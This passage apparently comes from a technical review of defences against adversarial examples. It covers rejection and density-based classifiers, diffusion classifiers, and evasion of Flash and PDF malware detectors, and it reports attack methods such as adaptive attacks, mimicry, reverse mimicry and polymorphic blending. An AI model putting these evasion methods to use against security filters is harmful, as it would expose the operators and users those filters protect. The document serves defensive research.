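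Unlike the 2015 design, their combiner is an ordinary neural network trained on both classes. Its input is 2,752 numbers from the inner layers of the other three models. Nothing in this kind of network makes the accepted region close around the legitimate data. Without an attack, the combined system classified every test example correctly, while the convolutional network alone was right on 99.98% of N-BaIoT and 99.76% of RIPE Atlas.

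The paper's abstract highlights an attack that succeeded 99% of the time against the convolutional network and never against the combined system. Other attacks succeeded much more often when the researchers aimed them at the combined system. The table gives the share of attacked inputs that each combined system accepted, or the highest share where a test included several attacks.

| Test | Attack aimed at the two-class model | Attack aimed at the combined system |
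|---|---|---|
| Barni and colleagues, photographs | 0% | 100% |
| Nowroozi and colleagues, N-BaIoT | 0.7% | 41% |
| Nowroozi and colleagues, RIPE Atlas | 0.8% | 22% |

The table doesn't show that the traffic system is more secure, because the photograph attack could change an image as much as it needed to. On N-BaIoT, the 41% came from L-BFGS, a slow method that looks for the smallest change that works. The Carlini–Wagner attack, also slow, reached about 30%, while four faster methods that step along the sign of the gradient failed completely. As with the small neural networks in the 2013 PDF test, those failures came from the search method, so the best attack's success rate is the relevant figure.

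Nowroozi and colleagues call a system secure if fewer than half of the attacks on it succeed. That standard is too lenient for a filter, since an attacker can prepare several versions of the same input and send only those that work. The attacks directly altered the numbers given to the classifier. Their formulas limit the size of the change but don't require that real network traffic could produce the result, so the attacks may overstate what an attacker could do in practice.

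### Rejecting unfamiliar objects

Some classifiers have no malicious class. *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017) studies iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects people show it. An image network trained by other researchers turns each picture into 4,096 features. A small classifier uses these features to pick the object, and the robot can retrain it whenever a person corrects a mistake. An attacker alters the picture slightly so that the robot mistakes, say, a bottle of detergent for a cup.

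The defence uses one RBF SVM per object to separate that object from all the others. A high score fₖ(x) means that x looks like object k. The robot chooses the object with the highest score if that score is above zero. Otherwise it rejects the picture and can ask a person for the label.

Like any RBF score, each fₖ(x) approaches its constant term far from the training images. If all the constants are negative, the robot therefore rejects images that are far enough from the training images. Lowering the constants further makes it reject more altered images, but also more genuine ones.

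Melis and colleagues distinguish between two ways an altered picture can fool a classifier. Its features may land in a blind spot of the feature space, a problem that a better classifier on top of the network can fix. Or they may land among the features of real pictures of another object. No boundary in that feature space can separate the two, so only a change in the network that computes the features would help.

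They tested the defence on 28 objects, with 100 training pictures of each, and counted a rejected attack as a success for the defence. Rejection helped in most of the tests. Small alterations raised the accuracy, because slightly altered pictures fell into blind spots and the robot rejected them. Larger alterations moved the pictures into the region of another object, and the robot accepted them. The researchers then made the threshold stricter, so that each SVM missed 5% more of its own object's pictures. This improved security significantly, but the robot also rejected more unaltered pictures.

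To find out why the pictures drift so easily, the researchers altered the training pictures with random changes and with changes chosen by the attack, keeping the total amount of change the same. The random changes moved the 4,096 features by 0.022 on average, while the attack's changes moved them by 2.386, more than 100 times as far. A small classifier at the end of the network can't correct for the larger shift.

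### Training the features for rejection

If the features are the weak point, one can train them together with the rejection rule. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, did this by replacing the last layer of an image network. Instead of weighted sums of the features, the new layer computes a distance to each class:

dₖ(x) = ‖Aₖᵀf(x) + bₖ‖

Here f(x) is the features, and training sets Aₖ and bₖ along with the rest of the network. Training pulls each image towards its own class and pushes it away from every other class until it is a set margin away. The network assigns an image to the nearest class, but rejects it if that class is farther away than a threshold T.

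They tested this only on handwritten digits. Without rejection, the best versions labelled 99.2% of test digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network. For the attack tests, they lowered T until accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% or 95%, which means the network rejected about 1% or 4% of the digits it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

The attacks tried to turn each of 100 digits into each of the nine wrong digits. An attack that takes many small steps along the sign of the gradient succeeded for an average of 1.0 of the nine wrong digits against the ordinary network. It succeeded for 3.9 against the distance-based network at 98% accuracy, although it had to change the pixels about 3.5 times as much. Training the distance-based network on images with random noise added reduced this to 0.8, and the stricter threshold reduced it to 0.03. The same noise did not help the ordinary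 network.

The claim that these networks are very resistant therefore depends mostly on the added noise and the strict threshold. The evidence is also weak, because the researchers ran attacks from a software library with default settings, and such attacks can stall where the score barely changes with the input.

### Checking several layers

In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) extend the method of Melis and colleagues, which they call neural rejection, to several layers of the network. An altered image that looks like a different object in the last layer may still look abnormal in an earlier one. Their system can be added to a trained network without retraining its features.

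It trains an RBF SVM on each of three layers to predict the class from that layer's features. Another RBF SVM, the combiner, takes the class scores from all three and produces final scores s₁, …, s_c, one for each of the c classes. The system rejects the image if no final score exceeds a threshold θ. The researchers train the combiner only on scores for images that the layer SVMs did not train on, so that it doesn't learn to rely on unrealistically good scores. Unlike the 2015 combiner, this one must separate the classes as well as enclose them.

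The researchers tested the system on handwritten digits and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In each of five runs, they trained the SVMs on 10,000 images and tested them on 1,000 others. They set θ so that the system rejected 10% of unaltered images.

A false rejection rate of 10% is high, given that Biggio and colleagues limited their spam and PDF filters to 1% false positives or less. The scoring also counts a rejected image as an error if it is unaltered but as a success if an attacker has altered it. A system that rejected everything would score 0% without an attack and 100% under every attack, so a system's accuracy under attack means little without its false rejection rate. Sotgiu and colleagues plot accuracy under attack against the false rejection rate, and both rise with θ.

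They also designed an attack with knowledge of the defence, known as an adaptive attack. An attack that only lowers the score of the correct class y can end up where every score is low, and the system rejects the image. Theirs searches within a fixed distance of the original image for the x′ that minimises

Ω(x′) = s_y(x′) − max s_j(x′)

where the maximum runs over the wrong classes and leaves out rejection. This lowers the correct class's score and raises that of a wrong class, until the wrong class passes θ if possible. At each step, the attack tries several step sizes up to about a thousand times the smallest, which helps it escape flat areas.

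Both rejection systems did much better than the undefended network, and using three layers was slightly better than using one. For moderate changes to the photographs, the single-layer system rejected more images but was less accurate overall, because it mislabelled more of the images it accepted. With larger changes, neither system could recognise the altered images, whose features by then resembled those of real images from the wrong class. Sotgiu and colleagues point out that every defence must fail eventually, since an attacker with no limit on changes could replace the image with a real one from another class. If accuracy never reaches zero in a test, the attack is probably too weak.

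### A stronger attack on the rejection systems

Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020) found in *FADER* that attacks on the three-layer system often got stuck inside the rejection region, where the slope is close to zero. Narrower bumps in the SVMs made this worse. They solved the problem by computing the slope from a copy of the system with wider bumps. The 2019 attack varied only the step size, so the earlier results probably overstate how secure the three-layer system is.

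Crecchi and colleagues also made both systems faster by replacing the SVMs with small RBF networks. An SVM compares each new image with many stored training examples, which for the single-layer system meant 736 comparisons per digit and about 5,300 per photograph. The RBF networks learn the positions and widths of a fixed number of bumps, and needed only 10 and 100. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, going from 98.4% to 98.5% on digits and from 91.5% to 91.1% on photographs. These figures must leave out the effect of rejection, because the systems still rejected 10% of legitimate images, which would limit accuracy to 90%.

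An attacker who didn't know about the defence did badly. On digits, accuracy rose again at the largest changes, because the attack changed the images so much that they no longer resembled any digit and the systems rejected them. The adaptive attack lowered accuracy steadily after a small initial rise. The largest changes in the photograph tests had a total size of 2, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 9 steps out of 255. Up to that size, the fast versions were about as accurate under attack as the slower originals, and all of them were more accurate than the undefended network.

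## Are classifiers that model the density of each class more robust?

The systems in the previous section add a rejection rule to a classifier that learned only the boundary between classes. A generative classifier instead learns the density of each class. These densities show which class fits an input best and whether any class fits it at all.

### One set of densities for labelling and rejecting

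Let p(x|y) be the density of class y at the input x, and p(y) the share of inputs that belong to that class. Bayes' rule gives the probability that x belongs to class y:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x) = Σ p(x|y) p(y) over all classes

A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x) directly. Multiplying its output by a density p(x) would give a full model of the data, but would not change which class scores highest, because the factor is the same for every class. A generative classifier computes p(x|y) p(y) for each class. The sum of these over all classes is p(x), and an operator can reject any input for which p(x) is too small.

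Rejecting rare inputs has to be a separate step, because Bayes' rule divides by p(x) and so discards the information about how rare an input is. In the one-feature filter from the section on low-density penalties, legitimate inputs are centred on 0 and malicious ones on 4. Far to the left, where neither class has data, Bayes' rule alone would classify an input as legitimate with near certainty, as a discriminative classifier would. If the filter also flags any input whose density under the legitimate class is lower than that of 99% of legitimate inputs, it accepts only the interval from −2.58 to 2, and its false-positive rate rises from 2.3% to 2.8%.

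Modeling the density of each class is a simple way to enclose the legitimate data, provided that the densities are accurate. They are easy to estimate with one feature but become hard to estimate with thousands.

### Adding the attacks to the malicious class

The best-known generative classifier in security is naive Bayes, a standard method for spam filtering. It estimates how often each word occurs in each class and multiplies the probabilities as if words occurred independently. Spammers learned to evade it. In response, *Design of robust classifiers for adversarial environments* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2011) modeled how attacks change the data and used that model to design generative classifiers for spam filtering and biometric identity verification.

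Biggio and colleagues set out a model of this kind in their 2014 paper on security evaluation, where they used it to generate test data. In this report's notation it is

p(x|malicious) = a × p_attack(x) + (1 − a) × p₁(x)

Here a is the share of malicious inputs that attackers have altered, and p₁ is the density of malicious inputs in the collected data. The density of altered inputs, p_attack, can be specified by a formula or a set of simulated attacks. Legitimate inputs keep their original density.

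The effect on the boundary depends on what the designer assumes about p_attack. If a is 10% and altered inputs are spread evenly from −20 to 20, the one-feature filter accepts only the interval from −3.19 to 2.01, while its false-positive rate stays at 2.3%. An even spread of attacks has the same effect as the low-density penalty, since both add a small constant to the malicious side of the comparison.

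Suppose instead that attackers move half of the malicious inputs halfway towards the legitimate class, so that these inputs centre on 2. The boundary shifts from 2 to 1.33 and the false-positive rate rises to 9.2%. The filter also still misses attacks on the far left, because none of the assumed attacks go there. Modelling attacks explicitly therefore protects against the attacks the designer thought of, but causes many more false positives when those attacks resemble legitimate inputs.

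### Deep Bayes classifiers

Naive Bayes suits word lists but not photographs, where neighbouring pixels depend heavily on each other. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, replaced the independent factors with a variational autoencoder. This kind of network describes each image by a short list of hidden numbers z (64 of them for a handwritten digit). It learns how to rebuild an image from z and which values of z suit a given image. Their "deep Bayes" classifier computes a score for each class y from K = 10 random draws of z:

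log p(x, y) ≈ log [(1/K) Σₖ p(x, zₖ, y) / q(zₖ|x, y)]

The numerator is the model's joint density for the image, the hidden numbers and the label. Dividing by q, the density from which the network drew zₖ, corrects for drawing some values more often than others. The classifier picks the class with the highest score.

The researchers added three rejection rules. One rejects an image if its density p(x) is low, and another if its density under the predicted class is low. The third ignores density and rejects an image if its class probabilities are unusual for the predicted class. They set each threshold to reject 5% of the unaltered training images. The rules may reject new unaltered images more often, for the same reason that a density estimate rates its own training examples too highly.

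The study compared four generative versions with three discriminative ones built from similar parts. All seven correctly labelled over 98% of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The generative versions were generally more accurate under attack, but their accuracy was still low. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range, the stronger of two multi-step attacks reduced the generative versions' accuracy to between 1.5% and 8%.

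On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, two generative versions labelled fewer than half of the unaltered images correctly. Li and colleagues therefore ran most of their photograph tests on a two-class problem, aeroplanes against frogs, where accuracy exceeded 90%. There the density rules missed attacks that changed each pixel value by 10% of the range, a change people can easily see. For the full ten classes, the team modelled the density of features from an ordinary network instead of pixels. This kept accuracy at about 90%, compared with 93.6% for the ordinary network alone, and improved both robustness and detection.

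Li and colleagues also checked whether their results came from attacks getting stuck. Attacks that didn't use the classifier's gradient did worse than those that did, which they took as a sign that the gradient was informative. But this check missed a weakness that later attacks exposed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed attacks for thirteen published defences, including this one. They lowered its accuracy below 5% on both digits and photographs, and a further attack got past its detector.

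They found that three of the four terms in the score for each class, including the one that measures how well the model can rebuild the image, barely differed between classes. Only the term for how well z predicts the label affected the decision, so the density of the image had little influence even though the classifier was generative in design. The random draws also made the classifier unstable. It mislabelled an untouched image 5% to 10% of the time, so anyone could get an error by submitting the same image repeatedly.

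### Analysis by synthesis on handwritten digits

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained a separate autoencoder for each digit. To classify an image, their method, which they call analysis by synthesis, searches for the best imitation of it that each autoencoder can produce. The score of class y is

ℓ_y(x) = max over z of [−‖G_y(z) − x‖²/(2σ²) − D(z)] + constant

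G_y(z) is the image that the autoencoder for class y builds from z, σ sets the weight of pixel differences, and D(z) penalizes unusual values of z. The search tries 8,000 random values of z for each class, then improves the best one in 50 steps. It doesn't use the network that estimates z from the image, because an attacker could fool that network too.

The squared distance makes the score change gradually, which allows a guarantee. Suppose, leaving out D(z), that the correct class can build an image at distance 2 from x and the best any other class can do is 5. If an attacker changes x by a total of ε, the first distance is at most 2 + ε and the second is at least 5 − ε, so the label can't change as long as ε is below 1.5. With D(z) included, the average guaranteed distance over the test digits was 0.69, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method based on a discriminative network. The 0.69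 figure assumes that the search always finds the closest imitation.

The researchers also changed the final step, adding a constant η to each class's term before comparing them, so that the classifier isn't confident far from the data. If two classes have terms of 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁰ and η is 0.001, both end up with a probability of 50%, whereas without η the classifier would favour the first.

They attacked each model with many methods, including some that need no gradient and one built specifically for their own model, and counted a model as fooled on an image if any method worked. The table gives the percentage of digits each model still labelled correctly. A total change of 1.5 is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 5% of the brightness range.

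| Model | Untouched | Each pixel by up to 30% | Total change up to 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 0 | 8 | 19 |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8 | 88 | 35 | 0 |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0 | 8 | 80 | 78 |
| Analysis by synthesis, pixels rounded to black or white | 99.0 | 77 | 39 | 82 |

The adversarially trained network resisted the kind of change it had trained on but little else. The generative model did much better on the other two kinds, with no loss of accuracy, and the images that fooled it often looked like digits that a person might also misread. But no single version of the generative model did well on all three kinds.

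The false-positive cost is less clear. Schott and colleagues searched for noise images that each model would classify as a particular digit with at least 90% confidence, and found none for their own model. But they had chosen η so that the median confidence on unmodified digits was also 90%. A filter that required 90% confidence would therefore reject half of those digits, so this test doesn't show how well the model rejects noise at a practical threshold.

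Tramèr and colleagues left open whether their attacks would carry over to this model. The model's main weakness is that it scales poorly. The search makes classification slow, and a preliminary version labelled only 54% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

### Unrelated images can be more likely than the training data

Rejecting low-density inputs assumes that unfamiliar inputs have low density. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) describes a contrary finding by Eric Nalisnick and colleagues, known as the likelihood paradox. An image model trained on one collection of images can give higher likelihood, on average, to a different collection than to new images from its own.

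Even a good model can produce this paradox. Suppose an image has 3,072 values, as a CIFAR-10 photograph does, and each is independently drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log density of an image is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared values, so it is highest for a uniform grey image, where every value is 0. For typical images, that half-sum is about 1,536. In a second collection with a standard deviation of only 0.5, the images are flatter and greyer, and their half-sum is about 384. Their log density under the same model is therefore about 1,152 higher, although the first collection would practically never contain such an image.

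The reason is volume. Density is highest at the centre, but almost no space lies close to the centre, and nearly all the data falls in a thin shell further out. A density level set is still the smallest region that holds 99% of the data, but it includes the empty middle. (Density also depends on the choice of coordinates, as the section on legitimate data alone explained.)

Researchers responded with typicality tests, which reject an input if its log density is far from the usual value in either direction. In the example, the half-sum for genuine images has a standard deviation of about 39. Accepting only values within 2.58 standard deviations of the mean, or 1,536 ± 101, flags 1% of genuine images, and the flatter collection falls far outside this range. At the same false-positive rate, the limit on rare inputs is slightly looser, at 2.58 standard deviations instead of 2.33. Li and colleagues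 suggested the same remedy for their own detector but left it for later work. *Trust The Typical*, the 2026 text filter from the first section, applies the idea to prompts.

A typicality test still checks only one number. In the example, an image with a single value of 55.4 and zeros elsewhere has a half-sum of 1,536 and passes as perfectly typical, although no genuine image has a value 55 standard deviations from the average. An attacker who can compute the density only has to change an input until its density falls within the band.

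### Why a good density model can still miss attacks

Fetaya and colleagues proved that even a highly accurate generative classifier can fail to detect attacks. Their example uses two classes in a high-dimensional space. Nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, and a small share lies inside the ball. Nearly all of class 1 lies much further out, with a still smaller share inside the ball. The model matches class 1 exactly but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell together.

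With 100 dimensions and a shell 0.1 thick, the ball makes up only about 1/13,800 of the combined volume. Suppose that 1% of class 0 and 0.1% of class 1 really lie inside the ball. An input there is then ten times as likely to belong to class 0 as to class 1. But the model puts only 0.007% of class 0 inside, so it labels the input class 1 with 93% confidence. An attacker can take almost any input from class 0, move it inwards by at most 0.1, and get the wrong label. The model gives the moved input a higher density than the original, so a low-density rule won't flag it. Yet the model is close to the data by the usual measure of distance between distributions. Fetaya and colleagues show that it can be arbitrarily close, given enough dimensions and suitably small shares of each class inside the ball.

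Experiments on real models then used a flow, a network that transforms images reversibly and so gives an exact density. Training for likelihood alone produced poor classifiers, with 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, an image's label carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while a CIFAR-10 image takes roughly 10,000 bits to describe, so ignoring the label barely lowers a model's likelihood. Giving the label extra weight raised accuracy to about 84% but lowered the likelihood somewhat.

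This imbalance also weakens detection. The classifier assigns 99.999% probability to the correct class when the image's density under that class is only about a million times its density under the others. Ordinary images differ from each other in density by far larger factors. An image paired with the wrong label therefore doesn't have unusually low density, so the threshold can't detect it.

Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes, moving gradually from one to the other, and got opposite results for digits and photographs. For digits, the density dropped in between, and only 0.5% of the pairs stayed above the rejection threshold throughout. For photographs, the blends had slightly higher density on average than the real images, and every pair stayed above the threshold, even though it rejected 21.4% of genuine test photographs. Since the blends had densities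 close to those of real images, a typicality test would probably have missed most of them too.

One attack exploits this by starting from a real image of the wrong class and moving towards the target image, checking at each step that the model still accepts it. For changes of a limited size, it succeeded on every photograph and on none of the digits. Putting the digits on photographic backgrounds kept accuracy at 98% or more, but made the blends as acceptable to the model as they had been for photographs. The difference therefore comes from how much of an image is unrelated to its class. Most of the variation in digit images depends on the class, so a generative model that works on them may fail on richer data.

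### Using an ordinary classifier's scores as a density

Building a separate density model cost the deep Bayes and flow classifiers much of their accuracy. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) avoids this by finding a density in an ordinary classifier. If fₖ(x) is the network's score for class k before conversion to probabilities, define

p(x, k) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Z, so that log p(x) = log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) − log Z

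Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Apart from this constant, log p(x) is the negative of the energy that energy-based training uses as a penalty. The class probabilities are the same as before. If a network gives two classes the scores 10 and 0 for one image and 110 and 100 for another, the class probabilities are identical, but the second image's log density is 100 higher. Ordinary training does not determine this shift, but joint energy-based models (JEMs) learn it by maximising log p(x) along with the usual classification objective.

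Computing Z is infeasible for images, so each training update draws samples from the model, typically in about 20 noisy steps, then raises the density at real images and lowers it at the samples. The samples serve the same purpose as the reference points in a low-density penalty, except that they come from the model.

Early reports credited JEMs with better adversarial robustness. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested a JEM on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The JEM classified 92.9% of untouched images correctly, but only 8.2% when the attack could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 steps. JEMs are also somewhat less accurate than ordinary networks, according to *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022).

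Training on simulated attacks can make these classifiers more robust. *Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) used adversarial training to learn a density for each class. The resulting classifier performed about as well as an adversarially trained discriminative network of similar size on unmodified images and small attacks, and much better on attacks larger than those used in training. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) likewise treats attacked images as low-density points that should get high energy. In both cases, the robustness comes at least partly from training on attacks, so these results don't support the claim that modelling density is enough.

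### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. Training adds random noise ε to an image at many levels t and teaches a network to predict that noise. If the network also receives a class label y, its errors reveal how well the label fits. Chen and colleagues use the score

s_y(x) = −average over t and ε of w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²

where x_t is the noisy image, ε_θ is the network's prediction, and w_t is the weight of each noise level. Up to a constant, this is a lower bound on log p(x|y), so Bayes' rule turns the scores into class probabilities.

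Under attack, the method kept 35.9% accuracy with a trained diffusion model and 100% with an ideal one, which predicts the noise as well as possible on every training and test image. The ideal model has in effect memorised the test images with their labels, so its result shows little more than that a slightly altered photograph stays closest to its original.

The researchers try to improve it by adjusting each input before classifying it. They change each colour value by up to 8 steps so that the diffusion model assigns the image a higher likelihood, without using class labels. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each classifier labelled correctly. A total change of 0.5 is equivalent to altering every colour value by about 2 steps. The distortion attack shifts pixels slightly instead of recolouring them.

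| Classifier | Untouched | Up to 8 steps per value | Total change up to 0.5 | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained on changes per value | 93.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 2.9 |
| Adversarially trained on total change | 95.9 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 5.1 |
| Joint energy-based model | 92.9 | 8.2 | 26.4 | 0.1 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6 | 35.9 | 77.0 | 93.6 |
| Diffusion classifier with adjustment | 89.9 | 75.7 | 82.0 | 89.5 |

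The adjusted classifier resists all three attacks without training on any of them, while each adversarially trained network has at least one clear weakness. But it mislabels 10% of untouched images, compared with 4% to 7% for the adversarially trained networks.

Two details weaken the comparison. The test used 512 images, so a figure near 75% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and the lead over adversarial training is 4.8 points. The distortion attack didn't fool the unadjusted diffusion classifier on any image, which suggests that the attack's search failed rather than that the classifier is immune.

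The gradient is a bigger concern, because an exact attack on the adjustment takes so much memory that Chen and colleagues could run it only on a version with one adjustment step. Accuracy under that attack was 69.5%, slightly below the 70.9% of the adversarially trained network. An approximate attack gave a similar 69.9%, so they used it for the five-step version in the table. The approximation may be less reliable over five steps than over one.

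This classifier also doesn't reject anything. The class probabilities discard p(x), and the adjustment uses the density to move an unusual input towards the data instead of flagging it. In a security filter, that could turn a suspicious input into an acceptable one. The results therefore show how accurately the classifier labels slightly changed inputs, but not how many legitimate inputs a diffusion model would have to reject to block inputs unlike any legitimate one.

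### The position in 2025 and 2026

*AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of defences that use diffusion models, because it relies on misleading gradients, and that attacks which average over the defence's randomness do better. The paper is about purification, in which a diffusion model cleans an image before an ordinary network classifies it. Chen and colleagues had already lowered one purification method's accuracy under attack from 71.3% to 44.5% by using exact gradients and a suitable step size.

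The warning applies less strongly to diffusion classifiers, because their randomness barely affects the gradient. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly computed the gradient of the unadjusted classifier, it pointed in almost the same direction each time. The follow-up paper *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) still acknowledged that strong test results did not rule out successful adaptive attacks in the future, and aimed to provide guarantees of robustness.

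The amount of computation is the more immediate obstacle. A plain diffusion classifier runs its network once for every combination of class and noise level. With 10 classes and 1,000 noise levels, that is 10,000 runs per image, where an ordinary classifier needs one. Chen and colleagues changed the last layer to handle all classes at once, which would leave 1,000 runs. Using fewer noise levels hardly affects accuracy on untouched images but clearly reduces robustness. The computation also limits testing, because an attack has to repeat it many times. For this reason, *NADD* (2026), another purification method, still reports accuracy under adaptive attack on only 512 images.

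Adversarially trained networks therefore remain the standard. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, all rely on adversarial training. That paper uses diffusion models only during training, to supply synthetic images and to guide the network's internal features. This improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and adds no computation when the classifier is in use. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a classifier on the features of a trained diffusion model, without adversarial training, and reports good robustness.

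Spam filters and malware detectors mostly work on tables of counts, and there is much less evidence for this kind of data. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that researchers have developed and tested JEMs almost exclusively on images, so how well they model tabular data is still unknown.

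## What can an attacker who knows the defence still do?

An attacker who knows about an enclosing classifier can still imitate legitimate inputs. Tightening the boundary can't rule this out, because the classifier must still accept the inputs being imitated. Enclosure therefore removes the easy evasions, and its remaining value depends on how hard it is to look legitimate and still do harm. For example, it still works against a spammer who can get a message through only by deleting the advertisement.

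Many network attackers re-encode their code for every victim, so that it has no fixed pattern for a filter to search for. Anomaly detectors could still catch the re-encoded packets, which looked nothing like normal traffic. In 2006, Prahlad Fogla and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described polymorphic blending attacks, which also give the packets the statistics of normal traffic. They showed that these attacks could get past PAYL, a detector that learns how often each byte value occurs in normal packets. Byte frequencies reveal little about what a packet does, so an attack can match them and still work.

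### Weak boundaries and weak features

The University of Cagliari group behind the 2013 PDF study attributes evasion through blind spots to the learning algorithm and mimicry to the features. No boundary drawn in those features can prevent mimicry. Melis and colleagues applied this distinction to the robot's altered pictures, and Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues expressed it as a formula in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017).

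Let E(f) be the error rate of a classifier f on ordinary data, and Eₐ(f) its error rate after attackers have changed the malicious inputs. Let f* be the best possible classifier for the ordinary data and f′ the best possible one for the changed data. The attack raises the error of f* by Eₐ(f*) − E(f*), which is the sum of

feature weakness = Eₐ(f′) − E(f*)

learning weakness = Eₐ(f*) − Eₐ(f′)

Feature weakness is the rise in the lowest error any classifier could reach. Learning weakness is the part of the added error that retraining on the attacks could remove.

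In the one-feature filter from earlier sections, legitimate inputs centre on 0 and malicious ones on 4, the boundary lies at 2, and the error rate is about 2%. The table shows what happens if attackers shift all the malicious inputs to a new centre.

| New centre of the malicious inputs | Error of the original filter | Lowest possible error | Feature weakness (points) | Learning weakness (points) |
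|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 51% | 0% | −2 | 51 |
| 2 | 26% | 16% | 14 | 10 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 48 | 0 |

Moving the malicious inputs so that they centre on −10 fools the original filter completely, but it also makes them easier to separate from the legitimate ones. A filter that accepts only values from −2.58 to 2 would catch them all. Centring them on 0 instead gives them the same distribution as the legitimate inputs. Every filter's detection rate then equals its false-positive rate, which is 2.8% for the enclosing filter.

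*Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), concludes that designers should require features to be hard to manipulate as well as good at telling the classes apart.

### Flash files, where an attacker can add almost anything

Maiorca and colleagues tested the idea on Flash, the format behind many web animations and games at the time. Their detector counts 14 kinds of content in a file, such as frames, sounds and scripts, and how often the file's code refers to each of 4,724 standard functions and classes. They kept the 50 counts that best separated malicious files from legitimate ones and capped each at 10. On 6,635 files, a third of them malicious, a random forest caught more than 98% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 2%.

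The simulated attacker could only add items to a malicious file, since removing one might break it. Even with this limit, and with false positives fixed at 5%, every SVM, including the one with an RBF kernel, missed all the malware after 100 additions (a fifth of the 500 items that the caps allow). The random forest still caught 40% of the malware, but the researchers had designed the attack against an SVM and reused the same files on the forest, so an attack designed against the forest might evade it more often.

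They then added 3,000 attacked files to each training set and retrained. If the attacks had landed in blind spots, this should have solved most of the problem, but it barely helped. To find out why, the researchers measured how far the attacked malware overlapped with legitimate files, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

BC = ∫ √(p₀(x) pₐ(x)) dx

p₀ is the density of legitimate files and pₐ that of attacked malware. BC is 0 if the densities never overlap and 1 if they are identical. When the classes are equally common, the lowest possible error is at most BC/2. With 100 additions, the attack raised this upper bound by 7.6 percentage points against the original RBF classifier and by 13.1 points against the retrained one. Retraining had closed off the easier evasions, so the attack moved the malware closer to the legitimate files. The calculation treats both classes as bell-shaped with the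 same spread in every direction. This is crude for capped counts, so the increase is more informative than the exact figures.

Maiorca and colleagues attribute the result to the lack of an invariant feature, one that malware must have and legitimate files rarely do. None of the 50 features counted was much more common in malware than in legitimate files, so an attacker could match legitimate files on all of them by adding content.

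Retraining did help against malware not designed to evade this detector. The researchers trained on malware first seen before 2016 and tested on 787 malicious files from 2016. The RBF classifier caught 70% of them, and the retrained version caught 85%.

### PDF files, where the exploit has to stay

The attacker in the 2013 study could only add keywords, so that the exploit in the file would still work. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, describes a less restricted attack from 2016 that also removes and replaces parts of the file and runs each new version to check that it still does harm. The attack takes a great deal of computation and many queries to the detector, but it was very effective against two well-known detectors, PDFRate and Hidost.

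In earlier tests, Hidost's developers could usually fool versions built from decision trees by adding the features that most influenced its decisions, but this didn't fool the version with an RBF kernel. Copying features from legitimate files into malicious ones didn't fool the RBF version either. But these attacks were too simple. As Biggio and Roli recount, the same researchers later used a gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

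An attacker can also hide a small malicious payload in a legitimate file, which the survey calls reverse mimicry. The file starts out inside the accepted region, and the attacker only has to keep it there. Researchers tested several detectors, most of them trained on more than 20,000 files, on 500 files for each of three kinds of reverse mimicry. None reliably caught all three kinds. A detector that also used features of the embedded code and analysed embedded PDF files separately caught every attack of one kind but missed more than 30% of the other two.

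These results come from real files, whereas some attacks change only the list of feature values. Seven of the eleven evasion studies that the survey lists produced actual files. Turning a changed list back into a working file can be hard, because adding one object to a PDF may change other features or break the exploit. Tests that change only feature values can therefore overstate the danger, but they also miss some of an attacker's options. For instance, a detector may read a malformed PDF differently from the program that opens it. The classifier then receives the wrong features, so the shape of its boundary makes no difference.

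### The 2017 re-test of ten detectors

Image recognition is a cleaner test, because an altered image doesn't have to work as a program. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten methods from seven recent papers for detecting adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network mislabels them. Some methods used an additional network trained to recognise altered images, and others used statistical differences between altered and natural images.

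An attacker who knew the detector defeated all ten detectors. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two made it substantially harder, but only on simple images. Six also performed much worse than reported against an attacker who didn't know they existed, because the original tests had used weak attacks. One detector that read the network's inner layers caught 99% of the images altered by simple methods. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% and flagged 28% of natural images.

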